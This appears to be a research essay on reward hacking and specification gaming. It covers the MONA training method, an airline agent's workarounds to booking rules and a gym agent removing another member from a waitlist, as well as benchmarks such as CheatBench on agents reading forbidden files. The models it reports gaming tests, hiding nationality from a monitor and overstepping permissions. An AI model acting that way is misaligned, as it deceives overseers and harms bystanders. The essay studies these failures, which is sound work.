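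With no penalty, the AI did far worse than the reference policy on every task. In the traffic simulation, where the flawed reward was average speed, self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps so that traffic already on the highway moved faster. The new penalty prevented such failures and kept most of the possible improvement on two of the three tasks. On the pandemic task it lost almost nine-tenths of the improvement, presumably because the best rules were unlike the reference policy's. These figures are also optimistic, since they use the best of several penalty strengths for each method.

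For a chatbot that gives a single reply, the two ways of measuring are the same, because the reply is the whole outcome. Chi-squared did slightly better than KL in that setting, but the gap was smaller than the variation between KL runs. The choice between the two ways of measuring should matter more for agents that take many steps, because steps that each look ordinary can lead to an unusual outcome.

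### Whether limited optimization is worth its cost

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), considers agents, such as quantilizers, that optimize less strongly when choosing actions. It accepts the argument for them, that finding a loophole usually takes more optimization than finding the intended behavior. But it predicts a "significant performance cost", because the limit weakens all of the agent's planning, and does not expect the approach to be worth that loss.

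That is a forecast, since according to the plan, most such methods had not been tested on frontier systems. The pandemic result supports it, but the insulin result doesn't. Developers have already accepted some limits. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all the leading language models used KL penalties, which restrict training rather than the agent's choices afterward. Limits evidently reduce performance more when the best behavior is further from the reference policy, so the loss will be greatest on the tasks where people most want new ideas.

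*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that a limit is necessary anyway, because nobody can find out in advance when further optimization starts to do harm or at what level of capability people lose control. It says developers should therefore stop training early or restrict the model's size. But the same uncertainty makes the limit hard to set, because a developer who doesn't know where the danger begins can't tell whether a given margin is large enough. Demski and Garrabrant have the same worry about q, which a developer can keep lowering for better results until the system fails, possibly without warning.

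According to the DeepMind plan, a more promising approach is to shorten the agent's planning horizon and have an overseer approve single steps. Researchers had already tested this approach on language-model agents.

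## MONA, which rewards only steps an overseer can endorse

An overseer can usually judge one step of an agent's work more easily than a long plan. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) builds on this idea with a training method called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The agent learns as if each step were its last, while an overseer who looks ahead scores how useful the step seems. According to *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision" / MONA*, Holden Karnofsky had described the idea earlier and got it mainly from Paul Christiano.

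MONA addresses plans whose steps look harmless individually but together game the reward. Farquhar and colleagues call this *multi-step reward hacking*, an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to earn its reward. Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing it and changing the reward, which doesn't work if the overseer can't recognize the hack. MONA stops rewarding the agent for plans the overseer doesn't understand, though it doesn't help the overseer tell a hack from a brilliant idea like Move 37.

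### How each method credits a step

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits a step with its own reward and every reward that follows. If r is the reward at each step and T is the last step, the credit for step t is

r_t + γr_(t+1) + γ²r_(t+2) + … + γ^(T−t)r_T.

The discount γ, between 0 and 1, can make later rewards count for less. A step that earns nothing itself still gets a lot of credit if a large reward follows, which is how an agent learns to give up reward now for more later.

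MONA credits the same step with

r_t + A_t.

A_t is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the step will help with the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing where the step led, and later outcomes don't change it. Unlike a limit on distance from a reference policy, this allows a very unusual step as long as the overseer can see how it would help.

### Easy tests, then code that passes them

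Suppose a user asks an agent for a program that sorts lists. The agent first writes ten tests, each with an input and the correct output. It then writes the program, and its reward is the share of its own tests that the program passes.

Thorough tests would include jumbled lists, repeated numbers and an empty list. Easy tests might repeat one already sorted list ten times, so a program could pass them all by returning its input unchanged. Each of these easy tests is correct, so an overseer who checks them one by one may find nothing wrong.

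Say the overseer scores the thorough tests at 0.8 and the easy ones at 0.7. The agent is still a mediocre programmer, and its code passes 60 percent of the thorough tests. With no discount, the credit for writing the tests is as follows:

| Tests | Overseer's score | Share passed | Ordinary credit | MONA credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Easy | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 0.7 |

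Ordinary training reinforces easy tests, because the perfect score that follows outweighs the overseer's slightly lower opinion of them, while MONA reinforces thorough tests. Both methods then reward the agent for code that passes, but to pass thorough tests the agent has to learn to write code that sorts, unless it copies the expected answers into its program.

The overseer misses the trick in both cases and gives both agents the same scores. But MONA's effect depends on what those scores are. If the overseer gave both kinds of test 0.8, MONA would favor neither, and the agent would probably keep writing the tests it wrote before. If the overseer preferred the easy tests because they contained fewer mistakes, MONA would reinforce them too.

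### Programming, loans and a camera

Farquhar and colleagues ran this programming experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, training it on 649 Python problems and evaluating it on another 500. The model was already good at such problems, so they told it that it was a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement. A fixed copy of the model scored each test for validity and correctness but did not check whether the tests together covered the problem. The ordinary agent and the MONA agent received identical rewards and differed only in how training credited those rewards to their actions.

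After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing trivial tests, usually the same one ten times. When asked to sort a list of numbers, it wrote a program that returned the list unchanged and tested it on a list that was already sorted. The MONA agent's program sorted the list. The ordinary agent earned more training reward, but the MONA agent did better on a separate set of good tests that measured the true goal. This held over ten runs of each method.

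The result is good evidence that the way training assigns credit can cause this kind of hacking, but weaker evidence that MONA teaches an agent to write good tests. The overseer's score ignored coverage, so the MONA agent's more varied tests probably came from habits it already had. A model that started with worse habits might have kept them.

In the loan experiment, the agent rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalized any reference to nationality in the rewrite. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. A correct decision earned +1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4 (0.7 − 0.3).

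The ordinary agent got a nearly perfect score, and the monitor almost never penalized it. It had learned to hide each applicant's nationality in the wording of its summaries. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, its score fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, but the same change did not affect its decisions, which was the true goal.

The monitor does not seem to have taught the ordinary agent to hide nationality. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the agent still hid it. They think the model already tended to avoid the subject before this training.

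The last experiment used a simulated four-by-four grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 for every step. The researchers wanted it to push in only one box, and the run ended when the camera detected a box going in. But the agent could block the camera with one box and then push in both, for nearly 2 points. The true goal subtracted a point for the extra box, so this strategy earned nothing under it.

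*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives exact figures, from the DeepMind team's released data, for a neural network trained on this task. The ordinary agent blocked the camera and pushed in both boxes 91.5 percent of the time, and behaved as intended 7.7 percent of the time. The MONA agent never hacked and behaved as intended 99.9 percent of the time. MONA also corrected a network that initially hacked every time.

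The overseer in that experiment was close to ideal, because the researchers calculated its approval from the best way of doing the task as intended. When they added random errors to the approval, the most short-sighted agent did the task less reliably. They could make up for this by letting the agent count rewards from a few more steps ahead, but when it looked too far ahead, it learned to block the camera. In versions where blocking the camera took two or three boxes, the agent could safely look further ahead. But developers won't know how many steps an undiscovered hack takes, so they would have to set a cautious limit on how far ahead the agent looks.

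Farquhar and colleagues also tried an auction in which two agents could have colluded to keep prices low. The agents never settled on collusion under ordinary training, so there was nothing for MONA to prevent.

### What happens to a good plan nobody understands

MONA would probably have trained AlphaGo not to play Move 37. Suppose the move would raise the chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent, but a human expert gives it an approval of only 0.2 because it looks like a mistake, and gives a familiar move 0.6. Ordinary training would favor Move 37 because it leads to more wins, but MONA would favor the familiar move because the expert approves of it more. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that such a move would be "difficult, if not impossible" to achieve with MONA.

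The method can't avoid this drawback, because it treats a good move with a hidden purpose exactly like an easy test with a hidden purpose. In both cases the benefit comes later and the overseer doesn't foresee it, so the method rewards novel steps only when the overseer can foresee their benefit.

Rewarding only steps an overseer can endorse still leaves an agent more room than copying the overseer would. People can often recognize a good step that they wouldn't have thought of. Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this. If the approval equals the reward an expert could expect to earn after the step, an agent perfectly trained with MONA earns at least as much as the expert. An agent can also combine approved steps into a long plan and carry it out faster than any person could.

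The experiments show little about how far a MONA agent can surpass its overseer. In the comments on a blog post about *MONA* (Farquhar, Lindner and Shah), a reader asked whether the overseer could do just as well by choosing the steps itself. The reply was that the agents' true scores had risen during training, so they had learned something. This is weak evidence that they surpassed the overseer, because part of their reward came from running the code and checking the loan decisions, and the programming agent had started with instructions to do badly. Comparing the agents directly with an overseer that picks its own steps would give better evidence.

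### Approving exploration and getting help from AI

An overseer could approve some unfamiliar steps simply because they are easy to undo and someone might learn from them. The agent would then keep trying odd ideas instead of learning to avoid them. But the overseer has to approve each step before anyone knows how it turns out, so the agent can't learn which ideas worked. If 100 odd moves all get the same approval and one of them wins games, training won't favor that one over the other 99.

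AI systems could also help the overseer foresee the effects of a step. In one scheme from the discussion, two AI debaters argue about which of two possible steps is better until a human rater is convinced. A judge model learns to imitate the rater, and its scores serve as the approval the agent receives. The debate could explain some good steps that would otherwise look pointless. For example, a debater might point out that an odd stone in Go will support a fight on the other side of the board 20 moves later.

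Under the scheme, the rater should also score a leap they can't follow lower than a series of smaller steps to the same conclusion, even if the leap is correct. This rule is sensible if every good leap can be broken into steps that a person can follow, but it excludes ideas that can't be explained that way.

Another commenter worried that the agent would learn to produce steps that impress the judge and accomplish nothing. MONA doesn't remove this risk, because the agent is still rewarded for making its current step look good. Farquhar and colleagues call this *single-step reward hacking*, and they saw some of it in the programming experiment, where an agent wrote code that recognized each test and returned the stored answer. They argue that such hacks are easier to spot and usually less dangerous than a long plan. The argument depends on keeping steps small, since a single step that transfers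 a company's savings can do a lot of damage. They also warn that letting the agent explain its own steps may make such hacking more likely.

### Learning from outcomes between rounds

The most promising way to let in more novelty is for overseers to study finished runs and change what they approve in the next round of training. Professional Go players did something like this with AlphaGo's games after 2016. An expert who has studied those games might see the point of a shoulder hit on the fifth line and approve it next time. The model would first have to produce the new idea without any reinforcement, but MONA could reward it once overseers approved it.

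This brings back the original problem if the approval follows the results instead of the overseer's understanding of them. Suppose a team records the test scores from one round and trains a model to predict them from the agent's tests. In the sorting example, easy tests led to 1.0 and thorough ones to 0.6, so the model will give easy tests higher approval. MONA will then reinforce them in the next round, just as ordinary training would have done in the first. A human overseer who notices only that easy tests go with high scores will make the same mistake.

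Farquhar and colleagues demonstrated a similar failure with the loan applications. Instead of asking a model whether a summary looked good, they gave the summary to a fixed copy of the model, let it decide on the loan, and used the result as the approval. The agent went back to hiding nationality in its summaries, because the fixed copy responded to the hints without anyone having trained it to. Farquhar and colleagues rank the possible sources of approval roughly from the safest to the least safe:

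| Source of approval | What training can reinforce |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Steps the overseer could make use of |
| The overseer predicts how useful the step will be to the agent | Steps whose value the overseer can see |
| A prediction market or research team makes the prediction | Also hacks that the predictors notice and the overseer doesn't |
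| The overseer finishes the task, perhaps in a simulator, and uses the result | Also hacks that the agent can nudge the overseer into completing |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Any hack that works in the simulator |
| The agent finishes the task in the real world | Any hack, as in ordinary training |

The MONA paper suggests that in many cases, the reward for a step should be the overseer's prediction of how useful that step will be to the agent. This reward doesn't require the overseer to be able to finish the task, a requirement that would rule out many good steps.

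Some outcomes are safe to learn from, such as a win at Go or a score on tests that the agent can't see or influence. A team with a reliable measure of the true goal like these can train on it with ordinary reinforcement learning and allow moves like Move 37 from the start. MONA is meant for tasks that lack such a measure.

The rule against looking at outcomes can also be relaxed slightly. For an agent that uses a computer, one of the post's authors recommended letting the overseer see the immediate result of each action, such as the page that opens after a click. This seems safe and would prevent many silly errors. Even without it, the agent could still book a restaurant table, though somewhat inefficiently, because an overseer who wrongly approved a click on the menu could approve going back at the next step.

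### Replication and criticism

Heath's replication covers only the grid experiment. Heath reran the simplest version and took the neural-network results from the released data instead of training the networks again. Heath's new contribution was to replace the ideal overseer with a learned one. Two small models estimated the chances that a step belonged to the intended behavior and that it belonged to a hack, and the difference between the two estimates was used as the approval.

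With the best of these learned overseers, the agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. The training was too short to tell whether imperfect overseers make MONA agents useless. It lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. Longer training might produce a competent agent or bring the hacking back.

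A more basic criticism is that short-sighted training doesn't guarantee a short-sighted agent. Even an agent that learns only from approval may have to think far ahead to work out what a far-sighted overseer will approve. It could also have picked up long-term goals from other parts of its training. Farquhar and colleagues take this concern seriously and credit much of it to the AI researcher Richard Ngo. MONA removes one incentive for multi-step hacking, but a hack can still occur if each step looks good to the overseer.

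In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because those systems could do only limited harm and developers could still find and fix most reward hacking. One of them wrote in the discussion that not much serious reward hacking was happening. That claim is harder to defend for the agents of 2026. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, found that reward hacking grew with the length of the task. On its measure of reward hacking, the worst case was 21 percentage points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), which sets agents very long software tasks, describes attempts at gaming that took 30 to 40 steps or more, though none of them earned any reward. These results show that the problem is growing, but neither benchmark tested whether MONA would solve it.

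It is also unknown how much MONA reduces performance on ordinary work. A commenter asked for tests on tasks that the researchers hadn't chosen for being easy to hack. The team replied that it had tried more realistic settings but found it very hard to get even ordinary multi-step training to work on language models. The core team has since moved on to other projects.

Without such tests, a developer has little reason to switch to MONA. MONA agents will usually score lower on whatever the developer measures, and the developer doesn't see the hacks that MONA prevents. But some hidden hacks have visible effects later. For example, an agent might learn to skip error checks because its programs then run faster. The developer might never notice the habit, but could still find that code from a MONA-trained agent caused fewer failures over the following months.

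## An airline assistant that found a way around the rules

A company that uses a language model for customer service usually sets the model's limits in written rules. The model reads these rules before each conversation and has to apply them to requests that their author may never have thought of. In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude Opus 4.5, had found two ways around an airline's rules while trying to help passengers.

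The airline is fictional and comes from τ2-bench, a benchmark from the company Sierra. The model under test plays a service agent who can look up, book, change and cancel reservations, and a second language model plays the customer. One rule forbids changes to basic economy reservations, the cheapest kind, so the correct response in the benchmark is to refuse customers who ask for such changes.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the test report released with the model, describes two workarounds Opus 4.5 used instead. Sometimes it canceled the reservation and booked a new one for the dates the customer wanted, reasoning that this was not a "modification". At other times it used a rule that let any passenger, even in basic economy, change cabin while keeping the same flights. It upgraded the passenger to a cabin where the rules allowed flight changes, then changed the flights. It could also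 move the passenger back down afterward.

Nobody had told the model to look for loopholes, and the behavior persisted across several versions saved during training. Anthropic thought the model did this out of empathy for the customers. When a simulated customer had to reschedule after a death in the family, the model's written reasoning included "This is heartbreaking".

### Two verdicts from one company

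In the system card, Anthropic said the model was genuinely helpful but described a gap between following the letter of instructions and following their spirit. It advised businesses to write their rules more precisely, especially when they want to prevent an outcome and not just one way of reaching it. *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, Anthropic's launch post for the model, called the upgrade route "insightful (and legitimate)" and presented it as the kind of creative problem solving that customers valued. In the same post, Anthropic conceded that clever ways around a constraint could count as reward hacking in other contexts.

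The verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because the launch post covers only the upgrade. It omits canceling and rebooking, as well as moving the passenger back down, which is the hardest part to defend. But Anthropic also wrote the post to sell the model, so its praise deserves somewhat less weight.

The benchmark marked these workarounds as failures. Anthropic made a corrected version of the airline test and sent the corrections to the benchmark's authors:

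| Model | Original test | Corrected test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63% | 77.9% |

A footnote elsewhere in the system card gives Opus 4.5's score on the original test as 67.9 percent. Its score on the corrected test was almost 18 points higher. The corrections also fixed other faults in the tasks and the grading, and Anthropic doesn't report how much each one contributed, so the gain doesn't show how much the loopholes lowered the original score. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 tied on the original test but were ten points apart on the corrected one. Anthropic recommended against using the original to compare models or to measure how well they follow rules.

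### Who pays for the change of flight

In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) thought the model had behaved well. Human agents had done the same thing for Mowshowitz in exactly these situations, and Mowshowitz argued that an airline that dislikes the practice can fix its rule. Mowshowitz made an exception for agents explicitly told to follow the spirit of the rules. When other models were given the case, the responses from Grok 4.1, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 favored the airline, while Opus 4.5's response described the case as difficult but leaned toward the customer.

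The wording of the rules supports Mowshowitz. The airline chose to let basic economy passengers change cabin and economy passengers change flights. A passenger could change cabin in March and flights in April, and nobody would call it cheating. The passenger also pays the difference in fare, as noted in the model's reasoning ("This would cost more money"). Every step goes through the airline's booking system, so the airline has a complete record.

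The case against the workaround is that it defeats the purpose of the rule. An airline can sell basic economy cheaply because the ticket is inflexible, and travelers who might change their plans pay more for a flexible one. If they can buy flexibility only when they need it, they have little reason to pay for it in advance. A human agent who discovers the workaround will help a few passengers with it, but an AI agent that answers every call could offer it to all of them, and the rule would soon have no effect.

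Whether the airline loses money depends on what passengers would have done after a refusal. Suppose the upgrade costs $60, a new basic economy ticket for the later date costs $150, and some passengers would buy the new ticket while the rest would stay home. Leaving aside the value of the seats, the airline earns more from upgrades than from refusals if fewer than 40 percent (60/150) would have bought the new ticket. But if the agent moves passengers back down and refunds the $60, the airline earns nothing from the change and loses all the new tickets it would have sold. Whoever wrote the rule may know the real percentage, which the model has no access to.

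Canceling the reservation also leaves the passenger without a ticket if something goes wrong halfway, whereas a passenger who has upgraded still has one. If the last seat on the new flight sells before the agent books it, the agent may have no way to restore the old booking.

The customer has to hear about the upgrade to agree to the charge, but the airline, which is the agent's employer, learns about the workaround only if somebody reads the records. A considerate human employee might use the gap to help a grieving customer and then mention it to a manager, who could close the gap or approve its use.

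An upgrade that the passenger pays for and keeps is probably beneficial novelty, because the airline allowed both steps and receives the higher fare. Upgrading and then immediately downgrading is specification gaming, because the upgrade's only purpose is to get around the rule. Both judgments are guesses about what the airline would endorse, and no one can confirm them because the airline is imaginary.

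When Anthropic added to the company rules that their intent was to prevent any path to modification, the model stopped exploiting the loopholes. Anthropic published no figures, but the result suggests that the model had lacked information about the rule's purpose and would follow it when told. If the model applies the broader wording literally, though, it may also block harmless requests, such as moving a flight by a day for a passenger who upgraded last month for the legroom.

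### Good routes that the benchmark left out

Sierra's benchmark has a history of overlooking acceptable solutions. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) examined conversations from τ-bench, the benchmark's earlier version. In one, a customer with a family emergency asked to cancel a basic economy ticket, then to change its date, then to add insurance. OpenAI's GPT-5 correctly refused all three requests and offered a new ticket for $186, which the rules allowed. The customer accepted.

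The program playing the customer ended the conversation in that same message, so GPT-5 never made the booking, and the benchmark recorded a success. If GPT-5 had finished the job, the benchmark would have recorded a failure, because this task's scoring penalized any change to the airline's database. Cao and colleagues called GPT-5's handling of the request "arguably the best customer service in the entire corpus", although GPT-5 had also tried to transfer the customer to a human after the customer refused a transfer.

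This route resembles canceling and rebooking, but it doesn't defeat the rule's purpose, because the passenger pays for a second ticket and gets nothing back for the first. A test that accepts only refusal would mark both as failures.

The right way to handle the cabin upgrade is unsettled. Cao and colleagues faulted another model, Kimi-K2-Thinking, for not mentioning the cabin upgrade exception when it told a customer that basic economy tickets can't be changed. So an agent can fail τ2-bench for using the exception and lose marks in this study for not mentioning it. The study is also inconsistent, because it counted GPT-5's flat refusal to move the emergency customer's flight as correct.

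### When a stranger pays

The security expert Bruce Schneier used to tell hypothetical stories about AI agents that grant wishes in unwanted ways. In *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026), he described a real case from an Australian news report that August. A man asked an agent running on OpenClaw to book gym classes, and it soon reported that it could book them weeks further ahead than the gym allowed. He was fourth on the waitlist for another class, so he asked whether it could move him up. The agent removed the person at the top of the list, which made him third, and told him it had done so while testing what was possible.

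He asked the agent to undo this, but it could not put the other person back, according to *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (Bonk, 2026). Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) called the episode Australia's first known autonomous AI hack.

Like Opus 4.5, the agent took a customer's request and found a way to meet it that the software permitted. But the airline's written rules allowed each step of the upgrade, while the gym had no rule letting one member give up another's place and had only failed to prevent it. This harmed a stranger who had no part in the conversation, and the user found out too late to object. Even the early bookings put other members at a disadvantage, because each took a place in a class before they had a chance to book it.

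The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), a government agency responsible for cyber security, classed the incident as specification gaming. ASD (2026) advised people to use agents only for low-risk tasks and to approve and monitor the agents' actions, particularly where other people's bookings or accounts are involved.

To test whether the agent's behavior was a fluke, the security firm Aikido built an imitation of the gym's system and ran an OpenClaw agent using Claude Opus 4.6 on it ten times. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* (2026) reports that the agent got around the booking limit in nine runs, five of them after the user's first message, though nobody had told it to exploit a weakness. In two runs, it canceled another imaginary member's reservation.

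The behavior was therefore repeatable, at least in this setup, but two runs in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 3 to 56 percent. Aikido tested one version of OpenClaw on one application, with the model's extended reasoning switched off. Its researchers thought that leaving it on would have led to more refusals. Anthropic had warned when it released Opus 4.6 that the model was sometimes "overly agentic" and took risky actions without asking.

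### Obtaining the answers to a test

Opus 4.6 took a different kind of shortcut on BrowseComp, an OpenAI benchmark for agents that do research on the web. It obtained the benchmark's answers instead of working them out. No bystander lost anything, and the agent literally did the task, which was to give the right answer. But the people who run a benchmark already have the answers and want evidence of how well the agent does research. A copied answer gives them none, whereas the airline assistant's workaround still gets the passenger onto the right flight.

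In July 2026 another benchmark test led to a much more serious intrusion. OpenAI was testing its models' maximum cyber capability when a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype, gained access to Hugging Face, a platform where AI researchers share their work (ASD, 2026). *CHEATBENCH* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds that the agents were running with reduced safeguards and that they compromised research infrastructure before breaching Hugging Face. OpenAI identified reward gaming as a contributing factor.

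The reduced safeguards and the offensive task make this a poor guide to how an agent would behave when booking a flight. But Hugging Face had never agreed to take part, and no plausible reading of the test instructions permits breaking into another company. Phan and colleagues write that agents have now carried out several operations that would lead to felony charges if a person did them.

### How often agents take the shortcut

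*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) introduces eight situations in which a model could score well by doing something its users would not want. In one, a model had to summarize several files, one of which was empty, and could pass a loose automatic check by inventing a summary for it. In another, a sales assistant could reach its quota only by recording invalid sales, such as a colleague's. In a third, a customer service assistant could protect its ratings by sending the feedback link to friendly customers but not angry ones.

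Every leading model in the study gamed the task at least some of the time in most of the situations. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. These models are now old, but the study also looked for a cause by comparing four pairs of openly available models from before and after reinforcement learning that taught them to reason. Gaming became more common in every pair, with increases of 32 to 170 percent. At those rates, a model that gamed 20 percent of its tasks before the training would game about 26 to 54 percent of them afterward.

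The increase averaged 301 percent on coding tasks and 43 percent on the others. Coding problems with automatic checks were a large part of this training, so the models may have earned rewards for similar tricks. They may also have become better at noticing opportunities for such tricks, and some of the earlier models were too weak to complete the harder tasks with or without them. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not separate these explanations without access to the leading models' training runs.

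More reasoning on a given task had a weaker effect. All six models tested gamed more with high reasoning effort than with low, but for three the difference was within the margin of error. The two Claude models gamed as much or more with no reasoning. This fits what Aikido's researchers suspected, that turning reasoning off made their gym agent worse.

CheatBench, from the Center for AI Safety, tests newer agents. Phan and colleagues wrote tasks in ten categories, including mathematics, creative writing and chess. The context makes it clear that the agent should work independently, but a clue leads to a forbidden source of help. In one task, an agent has to design a protein for a manager who is assessing its ability, and a leftover file reveals where a colleague's successful designs are. The agent is cheating if it reads those designs, but not if it only notices the clue.

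| Agent | Average cheating score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | 70% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 72% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 75% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% |

The averages combine very different results. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in five of the categories but cheated in 62 percent of the mathematics episodes. In the protein task, an older model, Claude Opus 5, had seven designs rejected. It then wrote that using someone else's work would misrepresent its abilities, "so I shouldn't look at or copy it", but its next command opened the colleague's file.

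Every task contained a planted temptation, so these figures don't mean that Grok 4.7 cheats on 78 percent of ordinary work. In several categories, honest work could not succeed. The protein checker accepted only the planted designs, however good the agent's own were, and the checker in a jigsaw task rejected the true number of pieces. Phan and colleagues wanted to see what agents do when honest work isn't succeeding, and the scores are best read as a measure of that. They warn that a low score shows only that an agent passed up these particular opportunities.

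Small changes in the setup had large effects on cheating. In a separate chess test, the original instructions were to beat the best chess programs, which no language model can do by its own play. When Phan and colleagues changed one sentence to ask about playing ability against "other players", GPT-6 Astra's cheating fell from 90 to 15 percent of games and Claude Fable 5.1's fell from 30 percent to zero, with 20 games in each condition. Running Muse Spark 1.3 in general-purpose agent software instead of its maker's own raised its cheating rate from 42 to 97 percent. An envelope validated for a model in one piece of software may therefore be weak evidence of how the same model will behave in another.

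### Successes that broke the rules

An agent can complete a task while breaching procedure. Cao and colleagues, who work at the travel technology company Amadeus, had three models attempt each of the retail and airline tasks in τ-bench four times. They then gave GPT-5 the company rules and the full conversations and asked it whether the agent had obeyed the rules, described them accurately, reported data correctly, done what it claimed, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions. They called a success "corrupt" if the agent failed on any of these.

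| Model | Corrupt share of retail successes | Corrupt share of airline successes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 56% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 76% | 78% |

In either domain, no model completed more than 24 percent of the tasks properly on all four attempts. The researchers read all 131 corrupt airline successes and agreed with GPT-5 on roughly 95 percent. That check would not reveal breaches that GPT-5 had missed, including any of its own.

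Many of the breaches behind the 27 to 78 percent range were plain errors rather than specification gaming. Kimi changed one passenger's reservation correctly but told the passenger that an 11 p.m. flight left at 5 p.m. In another conversation, GPT-5 looked up a customer who falsely claimed to be a Gold member, saw that the membership was regular, and still described the customer to a human colleague as Gold. Actions or decisions that broke company rules made up 24 to 35 percent of the errors in the airline conversations, depending on the model, and few of them seem to have involved a loophole. The score also gives a trivial misstatement the same weight as an unauthorized refund.

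Even so, the result matters to anyone who wants to know whether an agent stayed within its envelope. The benchmark mainly checked the final state of the database, much as a checker in program search scores a finished program, and that state was correct in all of these cases.

### What instructions and asking first achieve

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent not to cheat. Phan and colleagues added one of two short reminders to the CheatBench tasks and measured the average score again:

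| Agent | No reminder | Told to do its own work | Told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 4% | 3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 16% | 13% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 37% | 22% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 80% | 59% |

A one-sentence instruction not to cheat almost eliminated cheating in one agent and barely helped in another. Fable 5.1 still cheated in 60 percent of the mathematics episodes despite the instruction. Such reminders may also work partly by suggesting that somebody is checking, though suspicion alone did not make agents honest. Agents that said they might be in an honesty test cheated in 75 percent of episodes, compared with 62 percent for the rest. Finding the planted file could explain both the suspicion and the cheating.

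Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues used more specific instructions that named the exact trick to avoid. Gaming fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. It almost disappeared in the sales task but fell much less in the coding tasks. As the researchers point out, a developer can forbid a trick by name only after somebody has thought of it. The airline remedy avoids this limitation by stating the outcome that the rule exists to prevent. Figures on how well that works in other settings would be useful.

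Another approach is to give the agent an acceptable way to fail. When the instructions let models skip a task they could not do, the rate of invented summaries of the empty file fell below 3 percent for every model except Grok, for which it fell to 7 percent. A similar option in the coding tasks had less effect. Across all three impossible tasks, such an option greatly reduced gaming by OpenAI's models and Grok, but gaming by the other models stayed the same or rose slightly.

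The value of disclosure depends on when it comes. A user who learns that a file was empty can supply the missing text, so the study of reasoning models did not count an answer as gaming if it admitted the problem. CheatBench generally counts an agent as having cheated even if it confesses afterward, because by then the colleague's work is no longer secret. The gym agent was quite open about what it had done, but this didn't help the person it had removed from the list.

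Asking the user first would have protected that person only if the user had said no. None of these studies measured how much harm requests for approval prevent, or how often people approve them without thinking. Requiring consent isn't enough either. In one τ-bench conversation, a customer wanted a refund sent to a travel certificate. The system rejected the certificate, and Kimi sent the money to the customer's gift card without asking, although the rules required explicit confirmation.

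The agent would also have to get approval from someone at the airline. A passenger will happily agree to a workaround that saves money at the airline's expense, so the agent can't tell from the passenger's consent whether the airline would object. Asking the airline needn't slow down every call. A supervisor could decide the first case and add the decision to the company rules, and the agent could then answer the next passenger immediately.

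## Experts judging AI results they did not expect

A supervisor who rules on an airline workaround can look up the fares and ask why the rule exists. A scientist reading an AI's proposal for an experiment often has much less to go on, because nobody has tried it and no proof checker or hardware limit applies to it. The scientist has to decide from a few pages whether the unfamiliar part is clever or useless.

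### Rating ideas on paper

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) tested how experts rate AI-generated research proposals. They paid 49 researchers in natural language processing, the study of software that handles human language, to each propose a new way of prompting a language model. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, wrote ideas on the same seven topics. It produced 4,000 ideas per topic, only about 200 of them distinct, and ranked them. A language model then rewrote every idea in the same style so that the writing wouldn't reveal whether it came from a person or the agent.

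Seventy-nine experts reviewed the ideas blind. On a scale of 1 to 10, they gave the AI ideas an average of 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. They rated the AI ideas a little more exciting and a little less feasible, though the difference in feasibility could easily be chance. Their overall scores correlated strongly with excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73), but hardly at all with feasibility (0.10).

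The human ideas were probably not the writers' best. Most writers thought of theirs on the spot, and on average they ranked it in the top 43 percent of their past ideas. The reviewers also often disagreed. Si and colleagues split the reviewers into two halves and found that the halves agreed 56 percent of the time about which ideas belonged in the top or bottom quarter, compared with 50 percent for guessing. By the same measure, agreement was 66 and 72 percent at two AI conferences, where reviewers read finished papers.

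### Scores after the work was done

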